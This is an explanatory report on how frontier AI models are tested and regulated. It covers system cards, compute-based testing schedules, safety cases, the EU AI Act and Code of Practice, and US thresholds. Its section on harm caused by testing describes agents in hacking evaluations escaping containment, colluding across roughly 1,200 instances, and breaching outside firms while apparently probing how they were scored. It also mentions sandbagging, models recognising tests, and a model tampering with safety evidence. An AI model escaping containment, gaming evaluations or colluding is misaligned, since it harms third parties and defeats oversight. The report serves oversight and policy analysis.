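Testers examine a model's safeguards separately from its capabilities by trying to get dangerous help from the version users will encounter. One approach is to pay outsiders for finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across many questions. *GPT 5.5*, blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's review of that model's system card, quotes OpenAI's offer of such a bounty. If nobody collects the money, the developer can claim that misuse is difficult, but the strength of that claim depends on how hard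 people tried. The result doesn't measure how much damage the model could do if someone stole it and removed the safeguards.

Alignment evaluations place the model in situations where it could misbehave. Anthropic's main one, an automated behavioural audit, tests the model in thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the company has added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best scores of any model so far, and was much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed the limits it was given.

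A developer still has to turn a good audit score into a claim about risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) does this through a chain of four claims: the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, the misalignment Anthropic knows about should do little harm, severe and pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely, and monitoring and other controls would probably limit much of the remaining harm. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. That would weaken the claim about unknown misalignment in particular, because that claim relies partly on how the models behave in tests.

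### How a system card combines the results

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, shows how a developer turns many tests into a few findings. Anthropic uses two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with making known weapons and CB-2 for help with making novel ones.

| Area | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Known weapons (CB-1) | Chemical and biological evaluations | Treated as reached; expanded biological safeguards |
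| Novel weapons (CB-2) | Results close to those of Claude Mythos 5.1, including several of its weaknesses | Not reached |
| AI research | Internal measures of the pace of development; outside testing | Far from replacing Anthropic's researchers |
| Hacking | Scores equal to or above those of Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 | No sign of novel offensive capabilities; wider margin against jailbreaks |
| Misalignment | August risk report | Low risk of catastrophic harm |

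Anthropic "treats" Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities, which is more cautious than claiming to have proved that it has them. It took a similar approach with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. According to a summary of that model's *System card* (2025), Anthropic could not rule out that the model would give significant help with such weapons, so it applied stronger safeguards. This approach avoids waiting for a trial in which novices succeed.

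Anthropic based its CB-2 finding for Opus 5.5 on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. Three weeks earlier, it had concluded that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2 because of certain weaknesses. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests and had not improved on several of these weaknesses, which limit its ability to stand in for scarce human experts. Anthropic therefore concluded that Opus 5.5 also fell short of CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, also relies on a comparison, with Claude Fable 5. Comparing models saves a great deal of work, but any mistake about the earlier model carries over to the later one, and a series of modest improvements could add up to a large one.

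MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for the assessment of Mythos 5.1 and noted that the assessment depends on evaluations that require a lot of human work. The newest automated CB-2 test that MCNAIR identified was an RNA design task from May.

According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the CB-2 threshold used to be about assisting moderately resourced teams with expert backing, but now requires that a model could functionally substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 called this a clarification. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, calls it a weakening because the new threshold is strictly harder to reach. He has a point, since a model could help an expert team considerably without being able to replace its best member. Anthropic's reasoning about Opus 5.5 depends on whether the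 model can substitute for scarce experts, so the same test results might have led to a different finding under the old wording.

Outside testing played a smaller part. METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and used five tasks, including a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. It wanted to know whether AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research or would now do so. Anthropic says METR's findings are consistent with its own. METR says it did not set out to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds and did not assess the model's alignment.

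According to the card, Opus 5.5 also refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated when tested as an agent without its usual additional safeguards. It was also the most willing to help with legitimate and dual-use security work, so the low refusal rate may be partly a side effect of being more useful. Whatever the reason, the outer safeguards have to stop more malicious requests.

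### What has changed since 2023

Very few evaluations were aimed at extreme harm when Shevlane and colleagues wrote their paper. They cited early tests of whether GPT-4 and Claude could spread by themselves, some work on using GPT-4 for hacking and for buying chemicals, and a game in which a model had to trick someone into saying a particular word. Developers now publish results for a single model on weapons, hacking, AI research and alignment, and researchers have run a randomised trial in a real laboratory.

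The models have improved even faster than the tests. AISI reported in April 2026 that two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks. No model could complete its expert-level tasks before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's autonomy tests are fully saturated, meaning that models score too high for the tests to distinguish between them, and that the company now relies on impressions.

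This has changed how developers reach their findings. When a model fails an easy test, its developer has a simple argument that the model is not dangerous. Once models pass, the developer has to argue about things that are harder to measure, such as whether a novice could act on the model's advice. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 puts less emphasis on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*. AISI has responded by making its tests harder, and is building simulated networks with active monitoring and defenders who respond to an attack in real time.

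## At what points must a model be tested?

The value of a test result depends partly on when the developer gets it, because a test can't prevent harm that has already happened. The EU's Code of Practice has rules on when to test, but companies worked out most of the detail first. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares three early company policies and finds that developers typically planned evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment.

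### From the plan to later updates

Before a training run there is no model to test, and the developer can only forecast from smaller or older ones. But at that point it can still choose to train a smaller model or delay the run until its security is better. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to forecast each model's capabilities before training, though only to inform its executives and board. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a forecast could stop training. In one example scenario, staff discover a better prompting technique and predict that the next model will reach a "critical" level of hacking ability within six months. The company then stops training that model until it has adequate safeguards. Early warning is useful because protection against biological and cyber risks can take a long time to build, as noted in *Thresholds for Frontier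 AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

During training, the developer can test the intermediate versions of the model it saves, called checkpoints. If a result is worrying, the developer can still stop the run before the model becomes more capable. But a checkpoint has not been through the later stages of training, so it may fail at tasks the finished model will do easily. Anthropic's answer in 2023 was to fine-tune checkpoints before testing them and to leave a margin for error. If a model turned out to have already passed the next danger level, the company would lock down access to its parameters, and senior staff would decide whether to delete them.

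Tests on the finished model give the best evidence of what it can do, and the developer can still withhold it from staff and customers. But somebody could steal the model as soon as it exists. Anthropic's 2023 policy used the term "containment risks" for dangers that arise from merely possessing a model. It therefore required stronger security before the company trained a model that needed it, rather than before release.

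The next step is usually internal deployment, in which the developer's own staff use the model for their work. The model may then have access to the company's code and the systems that train later models, so a test completed just before public release comes too late to prevent harm inside the company. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the worst case, in which a misaligned model manipulates the training of later models or tampers with evidence about their safety.

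Internal use can also reveal problems that the tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving a few staff access to a model trained for long tasks. They saw failures that the pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and improved its monitoring before letting some staff use the model again. OpenAI took this as support for deploying models gradually. The episode is also a reason to doubt that tests devised before people use a model will be complete.

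A test before public release can keep a dangerous capability from outsiders. If the developer plans to publish the model's parameters, this is the last test that can do so, because nobody can recall the copies. If the developer instead runs the model on its own computers, testing after release is also worthwhile, because new tools, better prompts and further fine-tuning can make the model more capable, and the developer can still add safeguards or withdraw it. In 2023 Anthropic committed to stop supplying a model to new customers if it discovered that it had underestimated the model's capabilities, and then to check existing uses for serious risks.

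### Compute as a timetable

The laws use compute to decide which models come under a duty, but companies also used it to decide when to repeat the tests. Anthropic's 2023 policy required the company to test again after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. OpenAI's policy of the same year called for tests as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including after a major algorithmic breakthrough or whenever effective compute more than doubled. Under its 2024 Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase.

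Effective compute accounts for better training methods as well as the raw number of operations. Anthropic suggested tracking it through the model's loss. Suppose a company last tested a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, and now trains one with 2 × 10^25 FLOP using methods twice as efficient. Raw compute has only doubled, but effective compute has quadrupled, so a rule that requires testing at every fourfold increase in effective compute would require new tests.

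The table shows what each interval requires of a developer that last tested at 10^25 and then scales up to 10^26 without changing its methods. If the interval is a factor of k, the number of tests is the largest whole number n for which k^n is at most 10.

| Interval | Tests due on the way to 10^26 | Number of tests | Next test due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold (OpenAI, 2023) | 2, 4 and 8 × 10^25 | 3 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
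| Fourfold (Anthropic, 2023) | 4 × 10^25 | 1 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| Sixfold (Google DeepMind, 2024) | 6 × 10^25 | 1 | 3.6 × 10^26 |

If the developer's methods also became four times as efficient, its effective compute would rise fortyfold. It would then have to run five tests under the twofold rule and two under either of the other rules.

Loss poorly predicts how much a model gains from tools and fine-tuning, so Anthropic also required a test every three months. For a company at the frontier, the three-month rule would usually have been the stricter one. At the growth rates Epoch AI gives for training runs and algorithms, effective compute doubles every two and a half to four months and quadruples every five to eight.

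Anthropic relaxed the calendar rule in October 2024. It kept the fourfold interval but replaced the three months with six months of accumulated improvements made after pre-training. According to the changelog in the current policy, the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over more thorough testing and better methods. This is a trade-off because some of the most informative tests, such as the biology trial with novices, are slow.

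### The margin between tests

A model will probably become more capable as training continues after a test. If tests only gave a warning at the level of ability the company feared, the model could pass that level between tests. Anthropic therefore designed the tests in its 2023 policy to give a warning early, with a safety buffer of about sixfold in effective compute.

Suppose a model would become dangerous at 6 × 10^25 FLOP of effective compute. With a sixfold buffer, tests show a warning from 10^25 upwards. In the worst case, the company tests the model just below 10^25 and sees no warning. With a fourfold interval, the next test is due just below 4 × 10^25, and it shows the warning. Effective compute can then grow by a factor of about 1.5 before the model becomes dangerous, which gives the testers time to finish while training continues. A sixfold interval would leave no time, because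 the second test would begin at about the point where the model became dangerous. A twofold interval would leave a factor of about three.

Nobody knows how much compute separates a warning sign from a dangerous capability. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* points out that in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. Another ability might change the risk over a threefold increase or less, in which case Anthropic's fourfold interval could be unsafe and OpenAI's twofold interval would be wiser. One example doesn't show that hacking or biological skills will emerge as quickly, but the objection is serious because a buffer only works if tests detect a weak form of the ability some time before the dangerous form appears.

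In 2024, Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer, explaining that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. It instead required informal estimates of how further scaling and research would change a model's test results. It also stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each capability threshold. This approach is more flexible, but it is harder for an outsider to check compliance than under a rule that requires testing at every fourfold increase in compute.

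### What the policies require now

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the version in force since July has no testing interval based on compute. Its main timetable requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report gives test results, describes safeguards and assesses whether the benefits of the company's models justify the risks. It covers every publicly deployed model. It also covers internal models that Anthropic has judged to pose significantly greater risks of serious misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports, including any that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

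Anthropic must write a separate analysis between Risk Reports in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model that is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed. The second is when it finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any model it has analysed publicly, and it must then publish within 30 days. This second requirement covers internal deployment, which is an improvement on rules that start with release. However, the 30 days run from the finding rather than from the day staff began to use the model, and the policy lets the model stay in use while Anthropic writes its analysis.

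OpenAI's current arrangements are harder to describe because the company is replacing them. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's summary of the April 2025 version, says that a model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. The company's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how it complies with EU and Californian law. That framework applies to models OpenAI has deployed externally, and to internal models only where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight.

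In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to cover training and deployment together. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Google DeepMind has kept the idea of an early warning. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of the 2025 policies, quotes the company's rule that its governance bodies must review and approve a response plan when a model reaches an "alert threshold".

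### When the test does the harm

All of these timetables assume that a model is safe to test, but this is not always true. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The model had not been released, so OpenAI was doing the kind of testing that a pre-deployment duty requires.

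METR's investigation, reported in August 2026, found that about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal the answers. A capable model that is trying hard enough to do well on a test can carry out a cyberattack that nobody intended.

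Anthropic disclosed similar incidents after OpenAI did. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that Claude models left their test environments and infiltrated three outside organisations. Anadolu Agency's report of July 2026 attributes this to misconfigured evaluations and dates the earliest of those evaluations to April, about three months before Anthropic's disclosure. A company could therefore complete its tests and publish the results before the public learns that the testing harmed anyone.

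Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reported that the company had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks, often with tools, and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold while it did smaller runs and collected more evidence of alignment.

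OpenAI then changed how it trains and tests models, putting stronger barriers around programs that run model-written code and between risky work and the internet. Before July, its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning runs and had not covered every run that used tools. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that give tools to models at least as capable as its Sol model. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot rule it out within 30 minutes, they should pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that running a model with monitoring takes roughly 20% more computation.

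Some evidence suggests that the monitoring works. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the July incident through the new system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. However, a replay is a fairly easy test because OpenAI already knew about the incident when it built the system.

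In a second escape in September, a model in training used a mistake in the network's configuration to reach the internet. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Detection was quick, but the barriers had failed again, a month after OpenAI announced that it was strengthening them. According to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The company now says developers should train frontier models without any live internet access.

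A duty to test before release would not have prevented any of these incidents. More frequent tests would not have helped either, and might have created more opportunities for an escape. The developer needs containment and monitoring in place before the first serious test, so it must choose them based on a forecast of what the model can do. According to Engadget, OpenAI has asked California to amend SB 53 to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could break through a third party's security and expose confidential information.

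### Safety cases before training

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies it to both development and deployment, on the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Under this approach, passing a test is only one piece of evidence. The developer must also explain why the test environment will hold and what happens if it does not.

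On 28 September 2026, eight days after the second escape, OpenAI proposed applying the idea to training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" because new abilities make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

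According to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the document must cover how the developer trains the model to be aligned, contains it and monitors it. Someone from another team writes a dissent that checks the argument for flaws and gives an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team must reply. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the run. If staff don't respond to a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. A newly discovered problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, triggers a plan to pause every run that depends on that case.

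This deals with the timing problem better than a test before release, because the argument has to be made before the model gains those abilities. The written dissent is also a good idea, since people who want a run to go ahead are badly placed to find reasons against it. But the people with a veto all work for OpenAI, and the company was still implementing the guidelines when it published them. Some of the evidence has to come from earlier versions of the model, so the argument still depends on a forecast.

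OpenAI has since proposed common checkpoints for the whole industry. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary from December, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate at each of a series of capability thresholds before going further. The proposal does not set the first threshold or the requirements for passing the check. One suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss, which Anthropic used in 2023 to track effective compute. Both have the same weakness, because reinforcement learning could make a model much better at hacking without making it much better at predicting text. OpenAI would therefore use perplexity only alongside other tests.

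## What does EU law require above 10^25 FLOP?

The EU AI Act attaches its testing duty to a legal class, the general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. The presumption that applies above 10^25 FLOP is the simplest way into that class, but there are others. The European Commission's *Article 51* page reproduces the current text, under which a model belongs to the class if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact. (Separate Commission guidelines cover how to estimate the compute and what happens when someone modifies a model.)

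Staying below the threshold therefore doesn't guarantee an exemption. If a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP performs as well as the best models, it meets the definition, and its provider has to notify the Commission. But this rule depends on providers comparing their models with their competitors' and reporting themselves.

### Contesting the presumption

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the requirement or of learning that it will. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, under the Act's recitals, providers are expected to learn this before training ends. A provider can avoid the classification only in exceptional cases, because of its model's specific characteristics. Its arguments must be based on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*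 (2025). If the Commission rejects them, the model remains classified. The text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page sets no deadline for the decision and does not suspend the provider's duties in the meantime.

This arrangement sensibly puts the burden of proof on the company, which has the best access to the evidence. The Commission needs only a compute figure to apply the duties, and a provider can still avoid them by showing that its model is harmless.

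Providers have to contest the classification too early, because their arguments go in with the notification, which may be due before the model exists. A provider could describe its training data or the test results of a smaller model, but it would have no results for the model in question. If later tests show that the model is harmless, Article 52 offers no clear way to reopen the matter, because its reassessment procedure applies only to models that the Commission has designated.

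### Designation below the threshold

If a provider has not reported a model below 10^25 FLOP, it is up to the Commission to designate the model, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, which has 60 members according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission applies the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the number of users. The proposal to regulate the protein model ESM3 relies on this power to designate. The provider of a designated model can request reassessment after six months, but only for new, detailed and objective reasons.

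*Beyond Training* points out that the EU's compute threshold ignores the computation a model uses to reason before it answers. The Commission could still designate a model that becomes highly capable by reasoning at length, but it would first have to find the model and then justify designating it.

### From four duties to a procedure

Article 55 of the EU AI Act gives the provider of a model in this class four duties:

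- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art protocols and tools, including documented adversarial testing;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, release or use;
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

The article does not specify how long the tests should last, who should run them or how much risk is acceptable. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns these duties into ten commitments. Independent experts wrote the Code, and the Commission has confirmed it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's Safety and Security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

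The imaginary company's first model, trained for sixteen weeks using 3 × 10^25 FLOP, illustrates the procedure. The table assumes that the company isn't certain it will cross the threshold until training starts, and that it begins its final tests when training ends.

| Week | Event | Source of the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Training starts | |
| 2 | Notification to the Commission due | Article 52: two weeks after the company knows |
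| Between 5 and 6 | Training compute passes 10^25 FLOP | |
| 6 | Safety framework due | Code: four weeks after notification |
| 16 | Training ends and full evaluations start | |
| 20 | Release, with the Model Report due | Code: 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations; report due by release |
| 23 | Full report due if the company sent an interim one | Code: up to 15 business days' delay |
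| 46 | Updated report due if the model is still among the company's most capable | Code: every six months |

### Before and during training

The framework is the company's general plan for managing systemic risk. It describes how the company will decide whether a risk is acceptable and which safeguards it will need as its models become more dangerous. The company also has to estimate in it when it will have a model at a higher danger level than any of its current ones. The company sends an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within five business days of approving the framework.

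The framework must also specify who is responsible for what. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes this as the part of the Code's governance rules that most needs clarification. One way to comply is to assign monitoring of the risk process to a senior executive who does not also run research or product development.

During training, the company runs lighter tests, which can be automated and don't have to meet the Code's full standards. The company chooses when to run them and can base the timing on dates, training compute, stages of development or the number of people with access. A worrying result should lead to a broader assessment or the full process. The Code sets no interval comparable to the fourfold rule in Anthropic's first policy, so a company could in principle space its tests widely, though it has to justify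 the choice in its framework.

### Which risks and what tests

The company must carry out a full assessment before release. It has to look for risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and it must always examine four specified risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm:** the model makes it much easier to carry out an attack, or makes an attack much more damaging.
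- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for example by finding software flaws automatically.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of important decision-makers.

For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. A scenario for cyber offence might involve a criminal with basic skills who uses the model to break into a hospital's network. The company then designs tests based on these scenarios. The Code allows many methods, from question sets to trials with human participants, but it also requires open-ended testing to find behaviour that nobody predicted. The results must be accurate, reproducible, and informative about what the model would do outside the test.

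Under the Code, testers must bring out the model's abilities at least as well as the people who might misuse it could, and give it the kind of tools it will have in use. A company that stopped a test while the model was still improving, as AISI did with Claude Mythos Preview, could fall short of the Code if the criminal in its scenario could afford more computation than the test used. Testers must also reduce the chance that a model deliberately underperforms. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the Code's elicitation standard with what eight developers reported about their own tests, such as whether they varied the computation available to the model.

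Evaluation teams need expertise in the risk, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and enough time. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. METR had ten with Claude Opus 5.5. This suggests that outside testers have been getting less time than the Code calls for, though it doesn't prove a breach, because METR was studying a narrower question.

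### When outsiders must test the model

Independent evaluators must also test the model to the same standards. They can't depend on the company financially or be under its control, though there is a wider dispute about how independent such testers are in practice. There are two exceptions, and a company that uses either one must justify that to the AI Office.

A company may go without outside evaluators if it searched for them early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

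It may also go without them if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A model qualifies only if the company foresees no materially different way for the harm to occur and knows of no difference between the models that would materially increase the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk.

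This avoids needless work when, for example, a company releases a smaller version of an existing model. But the reference model can be one that was on the market before July 2025 and never went through the Code's process. The Code also allows for minor gains and does not clearly stop a company from comparing each new model only with the previous one, so those gains could add up over several releases. Anthropic's comparison of Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1 carries the same risk.

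Outside testing continues after release. Unless the similarity exception applies, the company must give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. If the evaluators follow certain rules of conduct, the company may not retaliate against them, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

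### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

The company next estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. Under the Code, an estimate can be a label such as "moderate" instead of a number. The company then compares the model with danger levels, which the Code calls systemic risk tiers. Each of the four specified risks needs measurable tiers defined by capability, including at least one that the model has not reached.

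For hacking, the company might set its tiers at solving beginners' exercises, taking over an undefended network, and taking over a network with active defenders. If its model takes over the undefended network in one of ten attempts, it has reached the middle tier. But the Code requires a safety margin for problems such as weak elicitation, where testing fails to bring out everything the model can do, so the company also has to consider whether a better attacker could get the model to take over a network with active defenders.

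If the company finds the risk acceptable, it can proceed. If not, it must first add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model as necessary, and repeat the assessment.

The Code doesn't set how much risk is acceptable. According to *Beyond Training*, the legal critic Carey objects that the Act leaves private companies to define risk. The objection applies well here, because two companies with the same test results could make opposite decisions while each follows its own framework. However, the AI Office can see their reasoning, and measurable tiers make it harder for a company to reinterpret a bad result afterwards.

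### The Model Report and release

The company sends the AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers the risk acceptable and what would change that conclusion. The report also contains the relevant test results, any available reports by the independent evaluators, and the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months. For each relevant evaluation, the company must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, so officials can see what the model did as well as how the company scored it.

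The company doesn't need the Commission's approval to release the model. The report is due by the day the model goes on the market, but if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may send an interim report and delay the full one by up to 15 business days. The interim report must justify the release but doesn't have to include the detailed test results, so customers could be using the model for three weeks before officials see those results.

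After release, the company must update the report if anything seriously undermines its justification, such as a major new tool or a serious incident. It must also report serious incidents within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights.

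The Code also requires the company to secure its model against, among other threats, outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The requirement doesn't apply if the model is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download.

### Who signed, and what everyone else must show

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

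Article 55 still binds a company that doesn't sign the Code if its model counts as a systemic-risk model, and releasing the model under an open licence does not exempt the company. It has to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", which Article 55 does not define. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, says the AI Office expects providers either to have signed the Code or to comply with its chapters in another way. If so, the voluntary Code is close to a minimum standard. A non-signatory that tested its model for a week without outside evaluators would have to explain why that was adequate.

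Providers can rely on the Code to show compliance until a European harmonised standard is published, but following it is not conclusive evidence that they comply. Meeting the standard will create a presumption of compliance.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, with a transition period for models already on the market, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. In May 2026, before the Commission could enforce the duties, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had offered it access to a new hacking model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. Anthropic had met the Commission four or five times about Claude Mythos Preview but had not agreed to give access, although Britain's AISI had already tested the model.

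Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from providers and, if the answers are inadequate, evaluate a model itself. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that in extreme cases it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In September, the Commission was still building the secure test environments it needs to evaluate models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

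The Commission sent its first formal information requests in late August. Mätzler dates them to 24 August and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests by 26 August. In one set, the Commission asked developers of advanced models about safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

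Mondaq describes such requests as legally binding, but Mätzler reports that these were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request, although the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. Mondaq mentions no option to ignore requests about models, which come under Article 91, so the title probably did not make a reply optional.

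In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their models had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems. It had received their replies by 24 November. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission publicly confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. It had not fined either company.

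Any proceedings will have to settle whether the Act covers a model that is still being tested. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But Article 55 explicitly includes risks from a model's development, and a provider may have to notify the Commission before the model exists. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who said the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

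That position would let the Commission act on the summer's incidents, but it would also mean that a company had no duty under the Act to contain a model during tests until containment had already failed. Some legal experts argue that the Act covers only models already on the market. If they are right, even an escape would not bring an unreleased model under Article 55, however much compute the company had used to train it.

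## What do the laws with a 10^26 FLOP threshold require?

US policymakers have used 10^26 operations as a threshold since October 2023, but the duties it triggers have changed. A presidential order required developers to report test results to the federal government. A California bill would have required them to test their models and withhold any that posed too great a risk. The state laws that later passed require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

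### Executive Order 14110

A president needs authority from Congress to impose duties on companies. For Executive Order 14110, President Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the government direct private industry for national defence. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the order's text in the Federal Register, presents the reporting duty as a way to verify that safe and reliable AI is available for defence and critical infrastructure. Because Biden used an existing statute, he didn't need a new vote in Congress, but his successor could also cancel the duty by signing an order.

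Companies that were developing the most capable models, or intended to, had to tell the government about their current and planned training runs, who held the finished parameters, how they protected the runs and the parameters, and what their red-teaming found. The order was aimed at models that could help a non-expert make a weapon of mass destruction, automate powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control by deception. In practice, the duty applied above the order's temporary thresholds of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

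Owners of large computing clusters also had to report. A cluster counted if it sat in a single data centre and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second, enough to reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days. Reaching that speed would take about 320,000 A100 chips running at their rated speed. The owner had to report the cluster's location and total computing power, which officials could have compared with a developer's account of its training runs. The later state laws have no such requirement for cluster owners.

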